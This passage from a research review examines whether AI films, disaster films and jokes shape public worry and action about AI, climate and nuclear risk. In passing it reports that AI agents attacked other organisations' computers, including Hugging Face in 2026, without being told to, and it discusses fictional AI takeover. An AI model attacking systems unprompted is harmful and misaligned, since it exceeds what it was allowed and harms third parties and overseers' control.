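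Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, science-fiction fans were more supportive than non-viewers (2.89 against 2.30). But fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues were much less supportive than fans who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that hostile machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. On their estimates, the two patterns would largely cancel out in a fan who had both habits. Together with a third combination, they explained less than one percentage point of the variation in attitudes, so they are weak evidence for any theory about fiction.

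Science fiction fans may even come to favour technologies that fiction portrays as horrible. In February 2024 researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing the technology, although *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded people kept as servants and repeatedly electrocuted. The researchers' explanation is that even a frightening story gives viewers a concrete and sometimes exciting picture of what a technology might do.

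### Why tastes get in the way

People choose which films they watch, so these surveys can't separate the effects of films from existing differences between the people who watch them. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction may simply be more interested in technology.

A made-up example shows how much it can matter who chooses to watch. Half of a group of 200 people are technology enthusiasts. Suppose 80 of the enthusiasts and 40 of the others watch robot films, and the films have no effect on anyone. If 70% of the enthusiasts and 30% of the others like robots, then 68 of the 120 viewers like robots (57%), compared with 32 of the 80 non-viewers (40%). The films appear to raise the share of people who like robots by 17 percentage points.

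Now suppose that watching the films frightens people and makes each viewer 10 percentage points less likely to like robots. Then 56 of the 120 viewers like robots, or 47%. That is still more than the 40% of non-viewers, so a survey would wrongly suggest that the films make people like robots more. Riek and colleagues could therefore have found friendlier attitudes among viewers even if the films make people more afraid.

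Researchers can reduce the effect of existing differences between viewers and non-viewers by comparing people who are alike in other ways, as Brewer and colleagues did, but only on characteristics they have measured. Questioning the same people twice also helps, because each person's earlier attitude serves as a baseline. It doesn't remove the problem, though, since an enthusiast may both watch more films and warm to AI faster.

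Another difficulty is that non-viewers know the plots. A Hungarian student told Vicsek and Pinter, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If films shape opinion mainly through jokes, memes and conversation, people who never watch them will be affected almost as much as fans. A comparison of the two groups could then show no difference even if the films had changed everyone's mind.

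Brewer and colleagues asked about all science fiction in a single question, which may also hide effects, because *Star Trek* might reassure viewers about as much as *The Terminator* alarms them. The effect might also depend on what the survey asks about. The fans Young and Carpenter surveyed could like technology in general and still object to machines that decide whom to kill, which would explain why they look gloomier than the fans in the other surveys.

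### What students imagine

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had become familiar. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

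Students readily described bad futures, including wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third sometimes just named a film and assumed that the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. Most were about convenience, such as robots that cooked and cleaned, in a world much like the present. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of stories about good futures.

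Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. Mentioning a film does not prove that it influenced the student. Asking for a very negative future with robots in it almost prompts people to describe a film plot. Happy futures may also be hard to describe on any subject, because nothing goes wrong in them. Vicsek and Pinter could have checked this by asking the students to imagine good and bad futures for something that has inspired few films, such as farming.

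Two of the students thought the films highly realistic, six thought them entirely unrealistic, and nearly all the others thought they exaggerated a real problem. The students generally put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, which could explain part of the gap between worry and action. Someone who expects a machine takeover in 150 years can truthfully tell a pollster that AI could threaten humanity and still see no reason to change her vote.

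American polls fit this explanation only loosely. In 2023, fewer people called extinction by AI likely when asked about the next 50 years than when given no time limit, though the answer labels also differed. We also don't know whether films make people think the danger is so far off. Many films are set in the near future. In Terminator 2, released in 1991, Skynet was due to attack in 1997.

The students interviewed after ChatGPT's launch relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. Some thought chatbots made the films look more realistic, while others thought chatbots showed how exaggerated the films were. The last interviews took place in February 2025, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

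### Whether films make the danger thinkable

The most generous view of AI fiction is that it helps people imagine something that has never happened. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued this in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, written after the open letter of March 2023. He explained that people judge unfamiliar events by whatever examples come to mind most easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. History has few examples of new technology threatening everyone, so people turn to films. Experts do it too. Drezner noted that the investor Ian Hogarth referred to *Jurassic Park* in an essay warning about "God-like AI". Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, similarly argued that the Terminator helps the debate on autonomous weapons.

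Films clearly supply images of dangerous AI, but it is much less clear whether those images lead people to believe in the danger. Forty years after *The Terminator*, British adults in Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey were still far less likely to name AI than asteroids as a cause of human extinction, which suggests that a famous film is not enough to put a danger on people's minds. But most Americans accepted that AI might be catastrophic within months of ChatGPT's launch, and films may have made that easier by giving them something to compare it with. Pollsters cannot now test this by going back and asking the same question of people who had used ChatGPT but never heard of Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*.

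Fiction may matter more among people who work on policy than among voters. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter studied the campaign against autonomous weapons by interviewing its leaders and attending its main events. In the earlier *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she observed that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and bloggers rather than from the campaign groups, and that policy experts also use such references to make arguments less heated.

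### Whether films make the danger seem unreal

Other writers fear that films make warnings about AI easier to dismiss. According to Project Ploughshares' *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons*, people often bring up the Terminator scenario to brush aside serious questions about human control over weapons. Drezner's article was a response to a similar remark by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

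Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction by AI for two decades, complained in a 2007 essay that people kept answering him with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, which he called generalising from fictional evidence. A screenwriter picks events because they make good scenes, so a film provides no evidence about what will happen. It can still mislead people who know it is invented, because it sets the starting point for the discussion. They may argue about whether robots would rebel and never consider a danger that no film has shown. People who think AI is harmless because Skynet is silly are also generalising from fiction, like those who fear AI because of Skynet.

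Yudkowsky's point is mainly about how people ought to reason, and it would hold even if nobody had ever been misled. Whether films actually lead people to dismiss the danger is a separate question that researchers can test. Appel and colleagues describe a relevant experiment in which David Rapp and his co-authors put information into stories and later asked readers questions about the real world. Readers drew on the fantastic stories in their answers, but less than on the realistic ones.

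Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI for resembling film plots. This is plausible, since a few of the students they interviewed had become more positive about AI in reaction to what they saw as excessive gloom in films. But the researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

The available figures suggest that few people dismiss AI risk because it resembles science fiction. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, only 2.9% called the fear science fiction, and Carpenter found that the label "killer robots" did not make people take the weapons less seriously. Neither is a complete test, because a person may be influenced by a film without mentioning it, and robots that shoot people are easier to believe in than human extinction.

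A better experiment would give everyone the same warning about AI, add a reference to *The Terminator* for half of them, and then ask how likely they think extinction is and whether they will sign a petition. If fiction makes the danger seem unreal, the half who saw the film reference should sign less often.

### Whether Skynet takes worry from other dangers

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, object that films make people worry about AI too much. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders treated as having exceptional powers, and apply it to dangers. People will give more to save the Siberian tiger than the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered, and they similarly find Skynet more gripping than climate change.

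Agar and Vilaça rely on Elke Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry. If people can worry only so much, a charismatic danger takes worry away from duller ones. They distinguish between intrinsic reasons to worry more, such as new evidence that a danger is likely, and extrinsic ones, such as a well-made film. They think ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about AI, but that part of the increase in worry came from Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*. Their example is Elon Musk's conversation about superintelligence with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023, which people introduced with references to the film.

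They offer no data for this, and each step is open to question. An extrinsic cause of worry doesn't make the worry excessive. Agar and Vilaça accept that a film about climate change could bring public concern closer to what the danger deserves, and *The Terminator* could do the same for AI. To show that people worry too much, they would have to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, which they say they don't attempt. They also rely on the gap between Skynet and the language models of early 2025. That gap was still large in late 2026, but it had narrowed, because AI agents had by then attacked other organisations' computers without being told to.

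The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that people have a finite pool of worry. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in several countries paid less attention to climate change but worried about it as much as before. If AI has the same effect as the pandemic, stories about Skynet could reduce conversation and news coverage about climate change without making people worry less about it.

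The polls also don't suggest that Skynet has displaced much worry about other problems. In the British survey, climate change was the most common answer, far ahead of AI. Among the risks of AI, people most fear the more immediate harms that Agar and Vilaça think Skynet obscures. In the ABC poll of October 2026, about twice as many people saw a high risk of large job losses from AI as saw a high risk of extinction. Some displacement is still possible, since worry about climate change or jobs might have been even higher without the films.

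Researchers could test Agar and Vilaça's argument by showing a random half of participants a scene from *Terminator 2*, then asking all of them how worried they are about AI, climate change and pandemics, and giving each $10 to divide among charities working on the three. If the argument is right, the scene will reduce both worry about climate change and pandemics and donations to charities working on them. If only the donations fall, people can become more worried about AI without worrying less about other dangers, but their money is still limited.

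## Films about nuclear war, climate and comets: did viewers act?

Films about other catastrophes offer better evidence than AI films on whether fiction leads people to act. Some were released as single, heavily advertised events, so researchers could survey the same people before and after. Connect4Climate (2024), a World Bank programme, reviewed research on climate films and found that they generally raise concern and often make people more motivated to act. It also found that academics have concentrated on a few titles and only occasionally looked at behaviour.

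### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war and its aftermath in Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people watched, more than two in five Americans. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, writes that controversy over the film began well before it aired. Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of media coverage and says that the broadcast drew more of the public into the debate on nuclear weapons.

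Opinion polls at the time asked mostly about government policy and suggested that the film had changed little. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked households other questions two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. By then people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and fewer wanted to survive one. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

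That combination fits poorly with the theory that frightened people who feel powerless deny the danger. One possible reason is that the film's audience had a movement to join. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people had rallied in New York's Central Park for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and that November voters in several states had backed a freeze. But the researchers measured intentions to protest rather than attendance, and people can easily say they intend to protest without going.

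Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity around it, but other news may also have contributed. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva as new American missiles reached West Germany, which gave anyone interviewed afterwards new reasons to worry. That news can't easily explain why viewers' intentions rose more than other people's, though viewers may already have been becoming more interested in the subject.

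### Reagan and the missile treaty

Ronald Reagan watched the film. The Intercept (2022), advertising a discussion of the film, wrote that it "is said to have led" him to support the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles.

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". The film's influence on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is less clear. Reagan had proposed scrapping those missiles in November 1981, two years before he saw the film, and had said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In his diary entry on the film, he concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war. He then deployed the new missiles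 on schedule. The treaty came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow.

The film may have strengthened a conviction Reagan already held, and perhaps made him keener to negotiate, but the dates don't support the claim that it converted him.

### The Day After Tomorrow

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on a new ice age within days. Researchers in at least three countries studied its audience.

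In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz ran a national survey a week before the release and another about three weeks after it, and interviewed extra people who had seen the film. In Britain, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, gave filmgoers in Norwich questionnaires before and after the film, and analysed 301 complete pairs of responses. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, did the same with 1,118 people in six German cities. The American figures in the table compare viewers with non-viewers, while the European ones compare the same people before and after the film.

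| Country | Question | Non-viewers, or before | Viewers, or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Concerned about global warming | 72% | 83% |
| United States | Global warming likely to cause more intense weather within 50 years | 72% | Over 80% |
| Britain | Concern about climate change (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Britain | Likelihood of experiencing climate change in own lifetime (1 to 8) | 5.55 | 5.32 |
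| Germany | Climate change "very probable" | 42% | 26% |
| Germany | Climate protection expensive, but necessary and affordable | 62% | 71% |

Leiserowitz's essay *The Day After Tomorrow* concludes that a film can have "social impact at scale". The 11-point difference in concern is large, and he reports that the film's effects remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors. But he compared people who had seen the film with people who had not, and those already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see it. It is hard to guess how much this matters, because 5% of the Norwich filmgoers said they had come out of an interest in climate or environmental films, while 36% of the Germans gave an interest in the climate as a reason.

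Leiserowitz estimated that about 10% of Americans saw the film in cinemas. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised concern across the population by only about one point.

In Norwich, 61% of people gave the same answer about their concern before and after the film, 26% reported more concern afterwards and 12% reported less. Lowe and colleagues also found that concern about biodiversity and radioactive waste rose, while concern about poverty, AIDS and terrorism didn't change significantly. There was no sign that evening of the film drawing worry away from less vivid dangers, as Agar and Vilaça suppose vivid films do.

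After the film, the European viewers were less convinced that the danger was real or near. In Germany, more than half of those who had called climate change "very probable" beforehand chose a weaker answer afterwards. Most moved only to "rather probable", so the share of doubters rose by two points. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that people arrived with a picture of slow warming in distant places, saw a sudden ice age in New York, and became less sure what "climate change" meant. There was no control group, so some people may have answered differently the second time even without the film. But the drop had largely lasted when the researchers telephoned about 100 of the viewers four weeks later. Of these, 48 had said "very probable" before the film, 30 straight after it and 33 on the phone.

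A frightening film can make people more worried about an event while also making them think it less likely. A film in which AI kills everyone over a weekend might have the same effect on viewers who had expected something slower. A pollster who asked only about concern would count the film as a success and miss that viewers now thought the event less likely.

Leiserowitz's article on the 2004 surveys, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), also reports that many Americans were concerned about global warming but fewer actively worried about it. It suggests that this partly explains why people who express high concern give the issue low priority. The difference appeared among both people who had seen the film and people who had not.

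### What became of the good intentions

Straight after the film, 44% of the Norwich audience said they would try to do more for the climate, and 25% said they would try small things such as driving less. Under 3%, about eight people, said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government, even though the people most able to change the outcome in the film are politicians who ignore a scientist's warnings.

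Lowe and colleagues suspected that some of these pledges were for show, and held discussions with 11 of the filmgoers a month later. Their sense of urgency had faded. One participant reported recycling more. Another had thought about driving less, "but I like my car". A third complained that the film had ended without telling people what they could do. Eleven volunteers are too few to give a rate, but they were probably keener than the rest of the audience, which makes their loss of urgency more significant.

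The film did increase visits to websites about global warming, which researchers could count. Leiserowitz describes a later study, with Philip Solomon Hart, of six such sites. On the three that were running throughout, traffic rose sharply between 12 May and 11 June. The film opened on 28 May, so the rise began more than two weeks before the public could see it. Advertising and news coverage must have caused the early part, just as publicity may have affected people who never watched *The Day After*. Reading a website is also very different from action that takes substantial time, effort or money.

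Documentary makers usually want their viewers to act, so their films should be a more favourable test. *The Age of Stupid* (2009) mixes documentary with a fictional archivist who looks back from a ruined world in 2055. Viewers left more concerned, more motivated and with a stronger sense that they could do something. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera... action?*, calls that sense one of the most important influences on action. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals’ attitudes*, then found that none of the three gains measurably lasted, and that people's intentions did not necessarily lead to action. People's own accounts of why they had changed their habits were also unreliable, which weakens the testimony of the Norwich filmgoer who recycled more.

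The best evidence that a film led people to spend money on a cause comes from *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. The economist Grant Jacobsen (2011) studied purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to cancel out one's own emissions. In areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed the film, purchases rose by about 50% relative to other areas in the two months after its release. The areas had followed similar patterns at other times, so the film probably caused the rise. Few people bought offsets, so the increase was small in absolute terms. Jacobsen also found little sign that the new buyers bought again a year later.

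### Don't Look Up

In *Don't Look Up*, which Netflix released in December 2021, two astronomers find a comet that will destroy the Earth, and the president, the press and much of the public ignore the warning or profit from it. The director, Adam McKay, meant the comet to stand for climate change. Viewers streamed the film for about 150 million hours in one week, enough for about 65 million complete viewings.

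Marshall and Lu (2022), in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, used a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. They work for Potential Energy, which makes advertising about climate change. They report that watching the film made Democrats 1% more supportive of immediate government action on climate and independents 9% more supportive, but Republicans 15% less supportive. If the three groups were the same size, support would fall by nearly 2% on average.

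The Republican figure is probably not just chance. If a third of the respondents were Republicans and a fifth of those had seen the film, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 8 points. Republicans who chose to watch would presumably also be friendlier to the cause than other Republicans, which makes a drop more surprising. A likely reason is that the film's foolish president closely resembles Donald Trump, so Republicans may have felt mocked, a risk with any satire. But this is one survey by a group that tests messages, and it measured support for government action rather than anything viewers did.

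Fear of AI is much less partisan in America than fear of climate change, but a popular film about AI that ridiculed one party could make it more partisan.

### Hiroshima and the missing precedent

Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue against campaigning on extinction, accept that *The Day After* affected public opinion and policy. They argue that a warning about AI would do worse, even though nuclear war is also an existential threat, because nuclear war was not remote from human experience in 1983. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at school, and many millions had lived through the Second World War, when bombers burned cities across Europe and Asia. The film could draw on what its viewers already knew, but nobody has lived through anything like a takeover by AI.

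This argument is only partly convincing. The median American in 1983 was about 31, so was born after the war, and bombers had never burned cities on the American mainland. Most of the film's audience had only second-hand knowledge, from photographs, school drills and memories of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But there are no photographs of that kind for AI, so some of the contrast remains.

The climate films suggest that a precedent may matter less for frightening people, which seems to be the easier part, than for convincing them that the danger is real. Viewers in Norwich had never lived through a sudden ice age, yet their concern still rose. However, they became less convinced that climate change would happen in their lifetime. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in 2026 gives film-makers a true event to build on, but it left no physical destruction for them to show.

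Trippenbach and colleagues also name *Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about captive killer whales, among the films that mobilised the public. Attendance at SeaWorld fell the following year, and in 2016 the company stopped breeding the animals. Viewers who disliked what they saw could go somewhere else on holiday, and the company could see the result in its accounts, whereas viewers of a film about extinction have no similar purchase to give up.

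### Viewers with power

People keep telling the Reagan story because a president can act without a petition. If a film changed his mind, it could change policy even if it had no effect on the other 100 million viewers.

Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David in 2023, and that October he signed an executive order on AI safety. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden had seen faked images of himself and heard cloned voices. The case closely parallels Reagan's, since the concern came before the film and the aides who draft a policy have reason to tell reporters a good story about it.

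The evidence about elites is therefore weaker than the evidence about audiences, which at least includes before-and-after figures, but the possible effect on elites is much larger. Policies that depend on one person's conviction can also be short-lived. Donald Trump withdrew from Reagan's treaty in 2019 and revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A later president will find such a measure harder to drop if many voters care about it, but none of these films had a measured effect on voters that lasted for years.

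## Jokes, ridicule and satire

A joke about AI takes only a few seconds and can reach people who would never choose to watch a two-hour film about it. If laughing at a danger makes it seem less serious, jokes could help explain why many people who say AI might end humanity do little about it. But jokes could also encourage action by getting people to talk about a subject they would otherwise avoid.

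### How a joke could change concern

The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010 that people laugh at benign violations, which *Humorous Complaining* (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015) describes as things that seem "wrong yet okay". *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016) gives the example of a popular video of cats knocking over toddlers, which is funny only because no child gets hurt. On this theory, a joke about human extinction works only if extinction seems harmless for a moment, perhaps because it sounds far off or absurd. People who hear many such jokes might come to see the danger itself as harmless. But the theory also allows that people laugh because they already think the danger is harmless, which would make laughter a sign of low concern rather than a cause of it.

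Jokes can be used to calm people. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when shoppers in Taiwan were hoarding toilet paper, the government published a cartoon of the premier waving his behind with the caption "We only have one butt!" Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar …* (2024) reports that the anthropologist Jacob Tischer credits the campaign with reducing the hoarding. If he is right, the joke changed behaviour by making a shortage seem less alarming. Unlike those shoppers, few people who fear AI are acting on their fear.

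Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne described a second route in 2007. They gave 212 students monologues by the comedian Bill Maher, and another 204 a message based on Chris Rock's comedy, in funnier and more serious versions. Students who found the material funnier tended to like its source more, follow it more closely and argue with it less, but they were also more likely to dismiss it as just a joke. The funny version of Rock's message was no more persuasive than the serious one at first, but it had become more persuasive a week later. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, and one explanation is that people remember what a message claimed after they forget why they dismissed it. If jokes about AI work this way, someone might absorb the claim that AI could kill everyone without deciding whether to take it seriously.

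Humour may also make a frightening subject easier to face. Witte's model predicts that people deny threats that frighten them too much. If so, a joke that eased the fear might keep them listening. Schiro cites studies in which humour made a frightening problem seem safe enough to think about. But people who feel powerless about AI would still need a remedy, which humour wouldn't supply.

### Funny advertisements about serious problems

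*Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015) found that people thought a problem less important to solve after watching a funny public service advertisement about it than after watching a serious one. Schiro, who later reused the advertisements, lists ten pairs, each on a single subject. In the drunk driving pair, the funny advertisement compared drunk driving to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear, while the serious one showed police telling a mother and child that the father was dead.

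The second study is more relevant to the gap between worry and action because it measured behaviour. The researchers worked with a non-profit organisation that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health. Its funny advertisements prompted less searching for information than a serious one did.

Those comparisons show that the funny advertisements did worse than the serious ones, but not that they lowered concern. A scene with a crying child may have raised people's concern about drunk driving while the grizzly bear left it unchanged. To find out whether a joke lowers concern, the researchers would need a third group who saw no advertisement. The paired advertisements also differed in much more than their humour.

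Schiro's four studies found the same trivialising effect. In the first, Schiro showed the ten pairs to 509 people recruited online. Advertisements that tried to be funny made their subjects seem less serious, even when the joke failed. But people liked the funniest ones more, and those who liked an advertisement more tended to find it more persuasive, so a very funny advertisement could make up for this effect. Schiro concluded that humour may be worth using because it can reach more people, not because it persuades them better.

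If a serious video about AI persuades 2% of its viewers to write to their senator and a funny one persuades 1%, the funny one needs more than twice the audience to produce more letters. Online, a popular joke can reach a hundred times as many people as an earnest appeal. But if the funny video also makes viewers take later warnings less seriously, a larger audience would also do more harm.

McGraw and colleagues ran six studies using social media posts and online reviews, and found that funny complaints helped people who wanted to warn or entertain others. PsyPost (2015) quotes the researchers as saying that such complaints are less likely to win sympathy or get the problem fixed. A campaigner who jokes about extinction may therefore gain followers but be easier for a senator to ignore.

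### Fear against humour in climate messages

*Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (2018) compared the effects of humour and fear in climate change videos. Young adults watched a frightening, funny or informative video about climate change, or a control video. The frightening and funny videos both made people more willing to take part in climate activism than the control video did, but only the frightening one directly increased how risky they thought climate change was. The funny video thus seemed to make people more willing to act without first making them more afraid.

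That result did not hold up when Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (2022). They used the same videos and questions with a similar sample, and registered their plan in advance. Neither video had its earlier effect on the sample as a whole, though the funny video again made climate change seem riskier only to people aged 18 to 21. The researchers considered several explanations for the different results, including how quickly opinion on climate change was moving. Opinion on AI may be moving as fast, so a joke that works one year may not work the next.

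Satire may have more effect on people who start out unconvinced. Nautilus describes a 2018 experiment with a video from the satirical website *The Onion*, in which a fictional scientist complains about how much work it takes to fake global warming. Sceptics who watched it became more likely to believe climate change was real and thought it riskier, and the most sceptical changed most. In another 2018 experiment, people hesitant about the measles vaccine read extracts from the comedy programme *The Daily Show*, either as broadcast or with the jokes removed. The version with jokes reduced their hesitancy more and annoyed them less. The Nautilus article mentions no failed replications, and its writer performs stand-up comedy and clearly likes these results.

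The effect of a joke also depends on who finds it funny. University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) describes a test of a flu vaccination advertisement with the headline "Nobody's giving out free microchips in this economy", which makes fun of people who believe that vaccines contain microchips. People who found such messages funnier had more favourable attitudes and intentions and reacted less negatively. This is only a correlation, and people who already favour vaccination probably enjoy jokes about people who don't. *Don't Look Up* seems to have divided its audience in a similar way, since Republicans who watched it became less supportive of climate action.

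### A scientist's cartoon about AI

In *Wit meets wisdom* (2025), Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues tested how people respond to jokes about AI. In October 2020 they showed 2,212 Americans a made-up Twitter conversation in which a fictional scientist posted a cartoon about self-driving cars. One version had no joke. The others gave human traits to a machine, gently satirised AI, or did both. Participants rated on seven-point scales how amusing the conversation was, how likeable the scientist seemed, and whether the conversation was a legitimate and appropriate source of scientific information.

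The jokes raised amusement only slightly, by 0.32 points for each type alone and 0.53 for the two together. People who were more amused also liked the scientist more and considered the conversation more legitimate. Frank and colleagues concluded from this that humour can improve how the public sees scientists.

Their own estimates don't support such a favourable reading. Each joke also had a negative effect separate from its effect through amusement, presumably among people who weren't amused. A joke's overall effect on each rating is its effect on amusement multiplied by the effect of amusement on that rating, plus the separate effect.

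| Type of joke | Rating | Through amusement | Separate effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human traits | Scientist's likeability | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Satire | Scientist's likeability | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Both | Scientist's likeability | +0.25 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Human traits | Conversation's legitimacy | +0.15 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Satire | Conversation's legitimacy | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
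| Both | Conversation's legitimacy | +0.24 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

On average, the cartoon did not make the scientist more likeable or the conversation more legitimate. All six overall effects were slightly negative, though each was small enough to be due to chance. The apparent effect through amusement is also less certain, because the researchers could choose who saw a joke but not who enjoyed it, and cheerful people may rate everything highly. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that these relationships are correlational.

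The study is still somewhat reassuring for scientists who want to joke about AI, since a mild cartoon did Dr Devon little harm. But by design it excluded harsh satire, and it did not measure whether the cartoon changed how dangerous people thought AI was. A joke about a self-driving car in 2020 is also very different from one about the end of humanity.

### Laughing at AI's mistakes

Many popular jokes about AI are about its incompetence. *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery* (Trifunović, Mandić and Baković, 2026) collects about fifty examples from social media and online lists of AI failures. In one, Google's chatbot suggested adding petrol to spaghetti sauce to make it spicier. In a Serbian joke, a user asked ChatGPT the breed of Enapio, an invented dog supposedly mentioned in a song by Ana Bekuta, and it replied that Enapio was a mongrel. The user had taken a line about a man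 who got drunk and changed only the spaces between words, so that "pa se napio" became "pas Enapio". *Pas* is Serbian for dog.

Trifunović and colleagues, ethnographers in Belgrade, explain the mixture of fear and mockery with a theory by the philosopher Noël Carroll. In his theory, monsters frighten people because they are dangerous and don't fit ordinary categories, as a zombie is both alive and dead. Without the danger, the odd mixture is funny. AI combines a machine with something like a mind, so people can see it as a monster when they think it might take over and as a clown when it recommends petrol. Funny mistakes can also become dangerous, as when a lawyer cited invented court cases before a judge in 2023, or when a New York City chatbot told business owners that they could serve food that rodents had nibbled.

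The three researchers use such cases to argue that the risks people express through ridicule are more plausible than those they express through fear. They see the jokes as a warning system from AI users, whereas technology companies and some experts spread the talk of apocalypse. They also claim that mockery does not make people think AI is less risky.

The first claim partly reflects how they chose their material. They searched for jokes about AI's mistakes and for serious texts about apocalypse, so the jokes were bound to concern everyday failures. A collection of jokes about Skynet would have given a different impression.

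They offer no evidence from audiences for the second claim, and some of their own material counts against it. It includes a list titled as 28 failures that prove we are safe from robot overlords, "for now", and another titled as 35 failures that prove the robots aren't taking over anytime soon. The titles are jokes, but they invite people to reason like the survey respondent who pointed to Siri's mistakes. That reasoning is poor, because a system that is bad at recipes can still be good at breaking into computers.

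Mockery of AI's mistakes could therefore make people worry less about extinction and more about relying on AI at work. Someone who laughed at the lawyer might check a chatbot's references more carefully but also feel more certain that machines will never take over. This would fit the polls, in which more people fear immediate harms than extinction, but the polls don't record who had seen the jokes.

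### Laughter about extinction

The best-known case of people laughing about extinction by AI was at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an expert's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development stopped. The expert, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published it in *Time* the day before. Doocy asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery.

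The laughter does not show that Washington disbelieved the warning. Doocy's question was funny because it was such an understatement, and someone who took Yudkowsky entirely seriously might have laughed too. The incident is also a poor guide to what the government would do. When a reporter asked about extinction again that May, after the Center for AI Safety's statement, Jean-Pierre said that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities AI offered. President Biden signed his executive order on AI safety seven months after the laughter.

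Jokes may help specialists who disagree to keep talking. Carpenter suggested this in 2013, during the debate on autonomous weapons, after Tom Malinowski posted a satirical video full of science-fiction references on the legal blog Lawfare. Malinowski, a former Washington director of Human Rights Watch, wanted a precautionary approach to the weapons, and the lawyers he was arguing with opposed a ban. Carpenter called science fiction a "lubricant" in such debates because its silliness could make an ugly argument less hostile and remind opponents that they were fans of the same things. Carpenter was then proposing an idea for research, not reporting a finding, and Carpenter's later interviews with campaigners don't show how such jokes affect the public.

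People who worry about AI also make jokes about it. The most famous depicts a language model as a shoggoth, a many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. A Twitter user drew it in December 2022, with a small smiley-face mask to represent the training that makes a chatbot polite. The artist told *The New York Times* that Lovecraft's creatures are dangerous because they are indifferent to humans, not because they hate them. What researchers fear is closer to that indifference than to Skynet's anger. But people who don't know how companies train chatbots won't get the joke.

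AI researchers began using the term "p(doom)" half in jest for their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and journalists now ask company heads for theirs in earnest. The joke seems to have made it easier to talk about a number that would otherwise sound hysterical. Joking about the risk doesn't prove disbelief in it, since some of the people who make these jokes have built their careers around preventing the disaster.

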